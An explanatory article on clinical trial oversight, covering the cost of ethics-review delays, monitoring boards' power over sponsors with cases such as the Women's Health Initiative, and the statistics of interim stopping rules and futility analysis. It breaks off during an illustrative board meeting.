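About 760,000 Americans went to hospital with heart attacks in 1987. Some 31% would have been eligible for the treatment, which makes 19,633 a month. The treatment lowered the death rate by about 5.6 percentage points. American hospitals enrolled 12 patients a month, and if they had matched Britain's 177, the trial would have finished eight months sooner. Finally, doctors' use of the treatment rose by about 75 percentage points in the decade after the trial. The result was 6,538 deaths in the United States alone. (The rounded figures give nearly 6,600; 5.55 points instead of 5.6 gives the published total.)

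The estimated death toll depends heavily on the inputs. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, put the delay at only six months, but the trial would have finished 20 months sooner if American doctors had matched Britain's enrolment per head of population. The estimate ranges from about 3,600 deaths, using the lowest plausible value of each uncertain input, to about 20,500, using the highest.

Hunter objects that most of this delay came from asking patients for informed consent rather than from the review process, and that researchers ought to ask for consent whether or not a board makes them. One can reply that nobody needs 1,750 words to consent to aspirin in the middle of a heart attack, but that is a complaint about long forms, not about prior review. Whitney and Schneider acknowledged that it is uncertain how much of the gap in enrolment was due to consent. Some of the later rise in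 streptokinase use would probably have happened without ISIS-2, because an Italian trial, GISSI, had already reported in 1986 that the drug saved lives.

ISIS-2 was also far more successful than most trials. Suppose a new drug would save 6,000 lives a year if it worked, but has only a 10% chance of working, and an ethics board delays its trial by two months. The expected loss is 6,000 × 2/12 × 0.10, or 100 lives. Counting only drugs that turned out to work would put the loss at 1,000. If the company and the hospitals spend the same two months negotiating their contract, the board adds no delay. And if the board improves the trial enough to raise the chance of finding a working drug from 10% to 11%, it saves an expected 60 lives a year and makes up for a two-month delay in 20 months.

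Still, review would have to avert a catastrophe to save 100 people in a trial with 400 participants. When a trial tests a treatment for a common and deadly disease, even a small chance of success can make a short delay more harmful than almost anything that could happen to the participants. For Alexander's questionnaire, the formula gives roughly zero on both sides.

Hunter also objects, less convincingly, that researchers work on other projects while they wait for approval, so the amount of research and the number of lives it saves stay about the same. But if review delays every trial by two months, patients get the resulting treatments two months later, even if no researcher has wasted a day. Christie's calculation is a crude measure of this loss.

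None of these calculations supports Alexander's figure of tens of thousands of deaths. Whitney and Schneider called ISIS-2 unusual and said it was rare for the delay of one study to cause thousands of deaths. A national total would require repeating the calculation for every successful trial in a year, which they proposed but did not do.

### What do boards prevent?

There is even less evidence about the harms that boards prevent, because when a board stops a dangerous study, there are no injuries to count. In a comment published by Astral Codex Ten, Whitney notes that there is no national database of proposals that boards rejected as abusive, and that he knows of no board that tries to track them. According to Hunter, the best evidence of benefit is indirect and includes a study of the letters in which British committees explained their decisions. Most of the harms those committees had prevented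 were fairly minor. The letters don't cover studies that researchers never proposed.

Reviews of the research have repeatedly found little evidence on whether ethics boards work. Abbott and Grady (2011) examined 43 studies of American boards and found a good deal about how boards were organised and how much they varied, but little on whether they protected subjects. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, searched more widely and found 198 studies. Three-quarters of these examined administrative processes, and only seven studied the people who take part in research. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of the 16 defined these terms in a measurable way. None of the 198 studies was a controlled trial of ethics review.

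More recent work has not filled the gap. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reported in 2023 that there was little or no published data on the outcomes of boards' reviews. The US Government Accountability Office also criticised the lack of outcome measurement that year. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* had criticised countries in 2008 for spending heavily on committees without testing whether they made research more ethical.

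Some of this would not be hard to test. Whitney mentions an experiment by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna in which people who read a short consent form understood the study better than those who read a longer one, and were more likely to realise that the drug might be dangerous. An agency could randomly assign low-risk proposals to a quick or a full review, then later ask the subjects what they had understood and whether anything had gone wrong. But deaths like Roche's are so rare that even a large experiment would probably miss a difference in the death rate.

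Defenders also argue that people join trials because they trust that somebody has checked them. Scandals can do great harm. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker (2018) studied what happened after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, comparing Black men with other groups, and people living near Tuskegee with people farther away. They estimated that the news made older Black men avoid doctors and shortened their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. If ethics boards prevent even one scandal of that size, the benefit may outweigh a great deal of delay. But their research measured use of ordinary medical care, not willingness to join trials, and it cannot show that boards prevent scandals. Pearce also cannot show that delay loses far more lives than review saves, since nobody has measured how many review saves.

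### Attempts to speed up review

The US government tried to reduce the burden when it revised the Common Rule. Most of the revision, often called the 2018 Common Rule, came into force in January 2019. It exempted more low-risk research and ended yearly renewals for many of the studies that still needed review. A study of a type on the government's list for expedited review now counts as minimal risk unless the reviewer finds otherwise (Morgan Lewis, 2019).

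The biggest change is that since January 2020, most federally funded US studies at several sites have had to use a single ethics board, so a repeat of Green's 43 reviews should no longer be possible. Tsan considers the problem of multiple reviews solved. But Pearce quotes a 2023 paper which concluded that many of the expected benefits "have yet to be realized" and that the policy had often shifted or even increased the burden. Hospitals have to negotiate agreements to rely on another institution's board, and some still do a local review.

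Shared review seems to be faster once those agreements are in place. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial in which the shared board took 11 months to approve the first hospital and then about one month for each of the others. It also cites an earlier comparison of company-sponsored trials, in which shared boards reached decisions in a fifth of the time local boards took. The first result comes from a single trial, and the companies and hospitals that chose a shared board in the comparison may have been better organised anyway.

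The federal requirement does not cover drug trials that companies pay for themselves, although many of these already use one commercial board for most sites. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a single-board rule for the multi-site trials the agency regulates in the US. Nearly four years later, the rule was still only a possibility, listed in Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) among the future plans in the health department's programme to speed up clinical trials.

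Britain has gone further in combining its reviews. Under regulations in force since 28 April 2026, a sponsor makes one application for a medicines trial, and the drug regulator and a research ethics committee consider it together and must decide within a time limit. The ethics committee keeps its veto. The regulations also allow simpler consent in some low-risk trials that compare medicines already in use. Most applicants had been using the combined process since 2022, so the law largely made existing practice permanent. It is too early to know whether the new provisions have saved time.

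The US has meanwhile cut back its oversight of ethics boards. On 31 March 2025, HHS ended the committee of outside experts that advised it on protecting research subjects, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. Public Citizen warns that federal oversight of research ethics is now under serious threat. A weaker regulator might make boards less fearful, which many of their critics want. It could also make them more cautious, if they can no longer get clear advice on what the rules allow.

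## Can a monitoring board stop a trial against the sponsor's wishes?

A monitoring board has no legal power to stop a trial. Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, the sponsor makes the final decision on any recommendation to stop. A sponsor that disagrees with its board may continue the trial, at least until a regulator or an ethics board intervenes.

The draft guidance is only advice. In July 2026, more than two years after publishing it, the FDA still listed it as neither final nor in effect, so the 2006 guidance remained current. Even the FDA's one binding rule on monitoring boards, which covers emergency research without consent, does not let the board end the trial.

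The FDA noted in 2006 that some public funders, including the NIH and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had required monitoring boards in certain trials. In those trials, the board usually advises the funding agency, which decides whether to stop the trial.

The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, is blunter. Its *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005) describes the sponsor as "free to neglect" a board's recommendations in whole or in part. The latest international standard for running trials also limits the board to making recommendations, according to ACRP's *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)*, a glossary entry from an association of research professionals. The main part of that standard has applied in the EU since July 2025, according to the agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

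### When the sponsor disagrees

The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020) made it harder for a sponsor to reject a board's advice quietly. Under this guidance, a sponsor that does so should write down its reasons. If the board advised stopping the trial, the agency strongly advises the sponsor to tell the ethics committees and the regulators.

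The same document describes how to handle a dispute. A board considering recommending that a trial stop should first review the evidence with outside experts in closed session. Enrolment may pause during this review. If the board then recommends stopping and the trial's steering committee disagrees, the two should try to resolve the disagreement. If they can't, the board and its experts should meet senior managers who have the power to decide but no part in the trial, and reach a common decision with them.

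The agency wants to keep such a disagreement from the investigators, because a doctor who hears that the board wants to stop the trial and the company wants to continue may withdraw or start choosing patients differently. If the two sides still cannot agree, the board "may see no choice" but to ask an ethics committee or a regulator to stop the trial. This is a real threat to the sponsor, because the board normally communicates with no one else.

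The FDA's draft does not cover what a board should do if a sponsor rejects its advice. The FDA may ask a sponsor to arrange a meeting with the board, for example when the agency has worrying data from another trial of the same drug.

### What gives the advice force

The board's main advantage is that it has seen results that the sponsor has not. Suppose that in the heart failure trial, 120 patients on the pill have died, compared with 80 on placebo, and the board advises stopping. The company doesn't know these numbers, so it has little basis for disputing the advice.

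The company can ask the board for the data. The FDA's draft suggests that the board share only as much as the company needs for its decision, and that the company limit who sees it. But if managers look at the deaths and decide to carry on, they will know how a supposedly blind trial is going. Any later change to the patients they enrol or the outcomes they count will look like an attempt to rescue the drug. The FDA might then give little weight to the final result, even though the company was paying for the trial mainly to get a result the FDA would accept.

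A safety warning from the board also legally obliges the sponsor to investigate whether the findings are reportable. If the sponsor concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused an unexpected rise in serious harms, it must tell the FDA and every investigator in the trial, normally within 15 days. If it decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to patients, federal regulations require it to end the trials that pose that risk within five working days.

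A weakness of both duties is that they depend on the sponsor's judgment. A company could decide in good faith that a difference of 120 deaths to 80 was due to chance. The FDA's draft recommends, but does not require, that sponsors report every safety recommendation from a board, including advice to lower a dose.

If the FDA does find out, it can impose a clinical hold, which binds the sponsor. The sponsor may not enrol anyone new, and must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA allows them to stay on it for their own safety. One ground is an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. The agency can give the order by telephone and explain it in writing within 30 days. When a British volunteer in AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine trials developed a serious neurological illness in September 2020, the company paused the trials itself. The British trial resumed within a week,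 but the FDA did not let the American one restart until 23 October.

An ethics board can also withdraw its approval, but it would probably do so only after the sponsor or an investigator had passed on the monitoring board's advice. If each hospital has a separate ethics board, a board that withdraws approval stops the trial only at its own hospital.

A company that continues a trial against the board's advice also risks lawsuits. If a patient then dies, the family's lawyers will want the board's letter, and a jury may not accept chance as an explanation. It is hard to know how much this fear influences sponsors, but it probably makes a written recommendation more powerful than a spoken one. The FDA's draft suggests giving the recommendation in both forms.

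Finally, members can resign or go public. Going public is risky because they have usually agreed to keep the results confidential, and they may ruin a good trial if they are wrong. Resigning reveals less, though a sponsor would have trouble explaining why its whole board had left mid-trial. The draft says that the board's charter should include procedures for telling the FDA when and why members join or leave, or the board disbands.

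### A divided board

In the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large American studies of women's health after the menopause, the funder had to decide what to do when its monitoring board could not. The funder was the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the successor to the institute that had commissioned the Greenberg Report. Two of the trials tested whether hormone pills prevent heart disease. One gave oestrogen plus progestin to 8,506 women and a placebo to 8,102. The other gave women who had had a hysterectomy either oestrogen alone or a placebo. The institute's director appointed one monitoring board for both trials.

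Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), the statisticians and officials who had access to the unblinded data, report in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* that by early 2000 the board saw higher rates of heart disease, strokes and blood clots in the lungs among women on hormones in both trials. The board advised telling the participants, and did so again in 2001. The investigators told them each time, without giving figures. In the board's own account, *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007) recall that members spent several years deliberating over what to recommend.

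The combined-hormone trial ended without a dispute. In spring 2002 the excess of breast cancer crossed its stopping boundary, and the overall balance of outcomes also pointed to harm. On 31 May the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial. The institute's director, who was at the meeting, accepted the recommendation.

The oestrogen-alone trial was much less clear. These are the counts, from data up to the end of August 2003, that Anderson and colleagues report for the analysis before the board's November meeting:

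| Outcome | Oestrogen (5,310 women) | Placebo (5,429 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 144 | 106 |
| Coronary heart disease | 166 | 169 |
| Breast cancer | 87 | 118 |
| Hip fracture | 29 | 57 |
| Any of the serious outcomes that counted towards stopping | 623 | 623 |
| Death from any cause | 258 | 248 |

Strokes were about 40% more common among women taking oestrogen, which was close to the stopping boundary but had not crossed it. But these women had half as many broken hips and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers. The same number of women in each group had at least one of the serious outcomes.

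The board met in November and talked again in December, but remained split. Some members wanted the women to stop taking the pills. Others would have let them continue, provided they were clearly informed about the strokes by letter. The institute set up a separate committee to review the results, and on 2 February 2004 the NIH decided to end the treatment.

Barbara Alving, the institute's acting director, gave the reasons a month later in *NIH Asks Participants in Women’s Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Study to Stop Study*. The NIH thought that an increased risk of stroke was unacceptable in healthy women in a research study, especially when the pills did not help their hearts, and that the results were unlikely to change by the planned end in 2005. The NHLBI's *WHI Study Finds No Heart Disease Benefit, Increased Stroke Risk With Estrogen* (2004) gives the final figures as 44 strokes a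 year per 10,000 women on oestrogen and 32 on placebo.

The NIH's decision to stop seems the better one, because another year would have brought a few more strokes for little new knowledge. The members who wanted to continue still had a reasonable argument, since the trial had not met its own rules for stopping and a frank letter would have let the women choose for themselves. The decision was easier for the NIH than it would have been for a company, because the NIH was not selling oestrogen, so this example is weak evidence of how a drug company would treat a divided board.

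### Stopping a trial that the board would let run

Sponsors can also end trials for reasons that have nothing to do with the patients. CONVINCE, a trial of 16,602 people with high blood pressure in 15 countries, compared a slow-release form of verapamil with two older and cheaper drugs, atenolol and hydrochlorothiazide. Its sponsor, the drug company Pharmacia, closed it two years early for commercial reasons.

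By then the patients had been in the trial for about three years on average. There had been 364 strokes, heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths in the verapamil group and 365 in the other. These were too few events to show that the treatments were equivalent, which was the trial's aim. The risk on verapamil could still have been anywhere from 12% lower to 18% higher.

When the results appeared in 2003, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie called the closure "a broken pact with researchers and patients" in the title of a *JAMA* editorial. The patients had accepted some risk and inconvenience to answer a medical question, and the company then decided that the answer was not worth the money. A monitoring board could do nothing about this, because it has no budget to finish a trial itself, even if it tells the sponsor that the trial is safe and worth finishing.

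Public funders do this too. Britain's Medical Research Council was paying for WISDOM, another large trial of hormone therapy, when the American combined-hormone trial stopped in 2002. The investigators argued for continuing, and the steering and monitoring committees supported them. *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* recounts that the council reviewed the American data and closed the trial that October. The council paid for closing visits and some statistical help, but key staff found other jobs before anyone could analyse the data, and the main results came out years late.

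In both cases the funder had the authority to decide, though the council had a better reason than Pharmacia. The American results suggested the treatment was likely to do more harm than good.

### The board that corrected a press release

AstraZeneca's dispute with its monitoring board was over what the company told the public. The board was overseeing a trial of the company's Covid vaccine that had enrolled more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The US government had helped pay for the trial, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another part of the NIH, had convened the board.

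On 22 March 2021 the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic Covid. It based the figure on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The board had seen later, less favourable data and wrote to the company and to government officials that day. According to The Washington Post, which obtained the letter, the board called the company's data "outdated and potentially misleading" and put the vaccine's effectiveness at between 69% and 74%.

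Shortly after midnight the institute said in a statement that the board was concerned. Two days later AstraZeneca released an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The figure in the full results, published that September, was 74%.

The gap was small, and the vaccine plainly worked. Some scientists worried that the public dispute would discourage more people from taking the vaccine than a figure five points too high would have. But few outside checks on a company work within three days. The board could act that quickly because it already had the data, and because a government agency received its letter and was willing to publish its concern. A board that reported only to the company would have had to break its promise of confidentiality to make its concern public.

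### Is this a veto?

None of these sponsors continued a trial after its board had told it to stop, so we cannot learn from these cases what happens when a sponsor does. An ethics board's refusal holds even if everyone else thinks it is mistaken, but a monitoring board that wants to end a trial has to persuade the sponsor or, if that fails, a regulator or an ethics board.

A monitoring board's advice comes closest to a veto when the treatment is hurting people, because the sponsor knows the FDA can then order a stop. Advice to stop for futility is easier to reject, because the drug may be doing no harm and the sponsor is mostly wasting its own money. Statisticians often design futility rules so that a sponsor can ignore them without raising the false positive rate. When a board advises stopping because the drug works, the sponsor may have a good reason to wait, since a trial that stops early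 will collect less data on safety and on how long the benefit lasts. In its draft, the FDA asks the board and the sponsor to consider whether they have enough of both.

It is difficult to judge from published cases how often sponsors reject advice to stop a trial, because they do not have to announce it when they do. Regulators could count these cases more easily because they can obtain the monitoring boards' records. The European Medicines Agency expects a company applying to sell a drug to submit all of the board's reports, including those from closed sessions, and the FDA may ask for the board's records after a trial ends. But a count from these files would miss drugs that companies abandoned before applying, and some of the worst disagreements may well have involved those drugs.

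## How does a monitoring board decide that the evidence is strong enough to stop?

Before a monitoring board advises a sponsor to stop a trial, it has to decide whether the difference between the groups is real. Suppose 200 patients have died in the heart failure trial, 80 on the pill and 120 on placebo. The pill may be saving lives, or random assignment may have put more of the sickest patients in the placebo group by chance.

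Statisticians start by working out how surprising the gap would be if the pill did nothing. They divide the difference between the groups by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. The result is the z-score. For deaths in two groups of equal size, a good approximation is:

z = (deaths on placebo − deaths on the pill) / √(total deaths)

Here that gives 40/√200, or 2.83. A useless pill would produce a z-score between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of trials, so researchers conventionally call anything outside that range statistically significant at the 5% level. Such a pill would produce a score at least as far from zero as 2.83 in about one trial in 200, so the p-value is about 0.005.

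### The trouble with looking more than once

The 5% convention works if researchers test the results once, at the end. A monitoring board may look five or ten times, and each look gives a chance difference another opportunity to pass 1.96. The statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe analysed the problem in 1969. According to a table in Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, five equally spaced tests at the 5% level give a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Ten tests give 19% and a hundred give 37%, and with endless testing a false positive becomes certain. Five tests on separate sets of patients would give 23%. The board's figure is lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

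Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect, in which patients in both groups had a 30% chance of success. With 142 patients in each group, the difference was not significant. After one more patient joined each group, one had 45 successes and the other had 29, and the p-value was 0.042. A researcher who stopped there would have reported a difference of 11 percentage points. At the end of the trial, the difference was still 16 successes, but the groups were about two and a half times as large and the p-value was 0.21.

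Early trials sometimes stopped as soon as a result became significant, according to Ellenberg. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials from the 1970s, 33 of 40 investigators had looked at their results before the trial ended, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

A board that looks at the data repeatedly can limit false positives by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with explaining this to doctors in a two-page note. He showed that for ten looks, a significance threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

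### Three stopping boundaries

Three boundaries are in common use. The table shows them for a version of the heart failure trial that ends after 500 deaths, with a look after every 100. Each cell gives the z-score the pill must reach and, in brackets, how many fewer deaths there must be on the pill than on placebo.

| Deaths so far | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.29 (34) | 2.41 (26) | 4.56 (46) |
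| 200 | 3.29 (48) | 2.41 (36) | 3.23 (46) |
| 300 | 3.29 (58) | 2.41 (42) | 2.63 (46) |
| 400 | 3.29 (66) | 2.41 (50) | 2.28 (46) |
| 500 | 1.96 (44) | 2.41 (54) | 2.04 (46) |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, which makes it the easiest to cross early. The drawback is that a trial that runs its full course still needs a z-score of 2.41 instead of 1.96.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts very high and falls with each look. With five looks, the threshold at look number k is 2.04 × √(5/k) (DeMets and Lan, 1994, *Interim Analysis*). In this trial, that requires the same lead, 46 deaths, at every look. The split would have to be 27 to 73 after 100 deaths, which would be very surprising, but only 227 to 273 after 500. DeMets and Lan distrust early results because there are few deaths, the first patients may not resemble later ones, and randomisation may not yet have balanced the groups.

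This caution requires few extra patients, because the final threshold is so close to 1.96. In a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, adding two interim analyses with an O'Brien–Fleming boundary raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560, according to the trial's protocol, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*.

Haybittle–Peto is the simplest stopping rule. At an interim look, the board considers stopping only if the p-value is below 0.001, which corresponds to a z-score of 3.29. Some versions use a z-score of 3 or 3.5 instead. The final test uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96. The overall false positive rate ends up slightly above 5%, but in simulations for *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates*, adding such a rule to a two-group trial with one interim look barely changed that rate.

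At the second look, there have been 80 deaths on the pill and 120 on placebo, so the pill group has had 40 fewer. A board using Pocock's boundary would consider stopping the trial for benefit, while a board using either of the other two boundaries would let it continue. Everyone therefore has to agree on the boundary before seeing any results.

In his paper, Pocock analysed a real trial as if its organisers had planned five looks at the data. The trial compared two drugs for advanced lymphoma with the same two plus a third. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and 23 of 67 on two, a z-score of 2.06. That would be significant on an ordinary test, and it would also just have crossed the O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 2.04. But it fell short of Pocock's own boundary of 2.41, and he called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

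Pocock's boundary has not been popular. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* reviewed 41 trials that had done interim analyses. Eight used Haybittle–Peto, eight used O'Brien–Fleming and only one used Pocock. Thirteen did not adjust for repeated looks at the data, although three of these had set a significance level for stopping.

*Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, a paper on cancer trials, reports that planning two analyses instead of one brings a large gain, but planning more than five adds little unless the expected difference is extremely large.

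### Spending the false positive rate

The original Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries were designed for a fixed number of equally spaced looks at the data, but boards meet when their members are free. In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol around 1980, the board scheduled its meetings by date, so the number of deaths between them varied. Critics also asked how the board would have adjusted the boundary if it had wanted an extra meeting. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved the problem in 1983 with the alpha spending function.

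Their method treats the false positive rate as a budget. The function α(t) fixes how much of the budget the trial may have used by point t, where t is the share of the planned information collected so far. In the heart failure trial, t is the number of deaths so far divided by 500. The function starts at zero and reaches the full false positive rate, α, when t is 1. The two common forms, which *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) also sets out, imitate the older boundaries:

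O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(c/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Φ(x) is the probability that a z-score will be below x if the drug does nothing. The constant c makes the first function equal α at the end of the trial. Companies often use a one-sided rate of 0.025, which counts only errors in the drug's favour. In that case, c is 2.24.

| Share of deaths observed | Spent, O'Brien–Fleming type | Spent, Pocock type |
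|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00001 | 0.0089 |
| 50% | 0.0015 | 0.0155 |
| 75% | 0.0096 | 0.0207 |
| 100% | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |

If companies ran 1,000 trials of useless drugs, about 25 would wrongly succeed under either function. By the halfway point, 15 or 16 would already have succeeded under the Pocock type and one or two under the O'Brien–Fleming type.

The statistician then converts the false-positive probability allowed at each look into a threshold. If the first look comes halfway through the trial, the O'Brien–Fleming type allows 0.0015. The threshold is therefore a z-score of 2.96, which a useless drug has a 0.0015 chance of exceeding. With the Pocock type, the threshold is 2.16. At the next look, the statistician works out how much more false-positive probability is allowed and finds the threshold that a useless drug would have exactly that chance of crossing for the first time at that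 look. If the first look is delayed until 53% of the deaths have occurred, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold becomes 2.87.

A board could abuse this freedom by meeting more often when the result is close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that with either of these functions, even more than doubling the number of looks at the data in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the false positive rate. Deliberate timing is riskier with a function that has sudden jumps, and it doubled the false positive rate in the worst case that other statisticians could construct.

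Some statisticians want to remove the schedule. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) proposes a measure of evidence that a board can check at any time. An e-value works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the drug does nothing. If that claim is true and the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. A trial that uses e-values usually needs more data to reach the same conclusion than one with scheduled checks.

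### When success has become unlikely

Boards often judge futility by conditional power, which is the probability that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumption about how well the treatment works.

Suppose the heart failure trial is halfway through, with 121 deaths on the pill and 129 on placebo, which gives a z-score of 0.5. If we ignore the small adjustment for interim looks, reaching 1.96 at the end would take about 44 fewer deaths on the pill than on placebo. The difference so far is eight, so it must grow by another 36 over the remaining 250 deaths.

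If the trend so far continues, the pill should gain only about eight more, and its chance of success is 4%. But the company assumed a stronger effect when it planned the trial. It chose the number of patients to give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the pill worked as well as assumed. A pill that good would gain about 31 more in the second half. That is five short of the target, but luck could easily make up the difference, so the chance of success is 39%. If the pill does nothing, the chance is 1%.

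The general formula, in Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, is:

Conditional power = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

Here θ is the z-score one would expect at the end of the trial under the chosen assumption. It is 2.80 for the effect assumed in a trial with 80% power, and z/√t, or 0.71, if the current trend holds. With z and t both equal to 0.5:

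- current trend: Φ((0.35 + 0.35 − 1.96) / 0.71) = Φ(−1.77) = 4%
- planned effect: Φ((0.35 + 1.40 − 1.96) / 0.71) = Φ(−0.29) = 39%

Trials often set the futility threshold at 10% or 20%, so a board looking at the same 250 deaths would consider stopping if it assumed the current trend would hold, but would continue the trial if it assumed the planned effect.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the planned effect, because the current trend fluctuates, especially early on. They considered a trial with 90% power in which the board looks at the data six times and stops whenever conditional power falls below 20%. If the board uses the current trend, the chance of detecting a drug that works falls from 90% to 69%. If it uses the planned effect, that chance stays at 87.5% or more, even with continuous monitoring. They also describe a lung cancer trial, LUME-Lung 2, that stopped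 enrolling patients when conditional power was 10% under the current trend but 62% under the planned effect. A year later, the main analysis showed that the drug had a significant benefit.

Assuming the planned effect also has a weakness, because the sponsor chose it in hope before the trial began and the data may since have made it look unrealistic. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that when a treatment had no effect, boards assuming the planned effect would take longer to recognise futility. Stopping wrongly can cause a useful drug to be abandoned, while stopping late costs money and exposes more patients to a useless one, so the planned effect is probably the better starting point for a new treatment that seems safe.

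A board can also avoid the choice by working backwards and asking what share of trials that only just succeed looked this bad half-way through. For a z-score of 0.5, it is about one in ten. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues call this share reverse conditional power and suggest stopping if it is 2.5% or lower, so by that rule the heart failure trial would continue.

Published reports rarely give readers enough information to check a futility decision. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two-thirds of the trials claimed futility without giving any statistical details. Eleven reported a value for conditional power, but only two of these stated the assumption behind it.

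### Why harm needs less proof

If the deaths at the second look were reversed, with 120 on the pill and 80 on placebo, the z-score would be −2.83. A board that applied the O'Brien–Fleming boundary in both directions would not consider stopping until the gap reached 46 deaths. Few members would be comfortable waiting that long, but the trial's designers can set a lower threshold for harm, perhaps Pocock's, which a gap of 40 would cross.

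The FDA's draft guidance also accepts less proof for stopping a trial because of harm than for stopping it because of benefit. One reason is that a mistake about benefit could lead doctors to give millions of people a useless pill, whereas a mistake about harm would mean abandoning a pill that nobody depends on yet. That loss can be large if the pill works, but the patients volunteered to help answer a question, and that doesn't oblige them to keep taking a pill that seems to be killing them just to put the proof beyond dispute.

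The argument is weaker when doctors already use the treatment widely. Many doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent deaths. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues note that only strong evidence of harm could have changed these doctors' minds, and if a trial had stopped at the first bad sign, the doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs.

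Repeated looks at the data can produce false alarms about harm too, and so can comparing many side effects at once. A board that tests 50 side effects at the 5% level should expect two or three statistically significant differences even if the drug is harmless. A formal stopping boundary for each side effect would be unwieldy, so members tend to ask whether a difference is large, whether it persists from one meeting to the next, and whether there is a biological reason to expect it.

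The board also needs to see whether the drug is working. Suppose 40 patients on the pill have had serious bleeding, against 15 on placebo. If 80 have died on the pill and 120 on placebo, most patients would accept the bleeding. If 100 have died in each group, the pill has no survival benefit to offset the bleeding. A board that saw only the side effects could not tell these situations apart. The FDA's draft therefore advises sponsors to give monitoring boards the data on benefit even when their main job is safety.

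Looking at benefit for this purpose still counts as an interim look. Ciolino and colleagues suggest setting a very low p-value threshold for stopping for benefit, such as 0.0001, so that the look has a negligible effect on the final analysis.

### The Bayesian alternative

The methods described so far are judged by how often they would go wrong over many trials. A Bayesian analysis instead gives the probability that the drug works. It starts with what people believed before the trial, called the prior, and updates that belief with the trial's results to get the posterior.

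A sceptical prior protects against early flukes. It works like adding imaginary patients who show no effect. Suppose there are 80 real deaths on the pill and 120 on placebo. If the board adds 100 imaginary deaths, split evenly between the two groups, the totals become 130 and 170. The z-score drops from 2.83 to 40/√300, or 2.31, and the probability that the pill is not saving lives rises from 0.2% to about 1%.

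The imaginary deaths matter most when there are few real ones. A z-score of 2.8 shrinks to 1.98 after 100 real deaths, but only to 2.50 after 400. A sceptical prior therefore has an effect like the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees* notes more generally that different stopping boundaries correspond to different prior beliefs, and suggests that doctors may find this more intuitive than spending p-values.

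Bayesian methods also make a futility analysis less dependent on a single assumed effect. Predictive power averages conditional power over all the effects the drug might have, giving more weight to those that fit the data and the prior. Half-way through the heart failure trial, with a z-score of 0.5 and a prior too vague to have much influence, predictive power is about 10%. Conditional power is 4% if the current trend continues and 39% if the drug has the planned effect.

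Some large trials have used Bayesian stopping rules. One example is a group of three trials that tested full doses of the blood thinner heparin in critically ill Covid patients (Ortega‐Villa et al.). The rule was to consider stopping for futility if there was at least a 95% probability that the benefit was smaller than a set minimum (an odds ratio of 1.2). The results met that threshold, and the trials stopped.

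The drawback is that people can disagree about the prior. The company might sincerely choose an optimistic one, and a regulator a sceptical one. DeMets and Lan also warn that frequent looks can raise the rate of false claims under Bayesian rules too, even though the posterior probability means the same thing however often the board calculates it. Designers can use simulations to find a threshold that keeps this rate acceptable.

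### One meeting

The board's third scheduled meeting in the heart failure trial might go as follows. The charter requires at least four of the five members to attend, including the biostatistician. The members have received a two-part report. The company has seen only the first part, which gives figures for all patients combined.

In the open session, the company's medical director and the lead investigator report that 300 patients have died, that 6% have stopped taking their tablets and that two hospitals are months behind with their records. The medical director also mentions a newly published trial in which a similar drug damaged some patients' kidneys. The members ask when the late records will arrive, and then the visitors leave.

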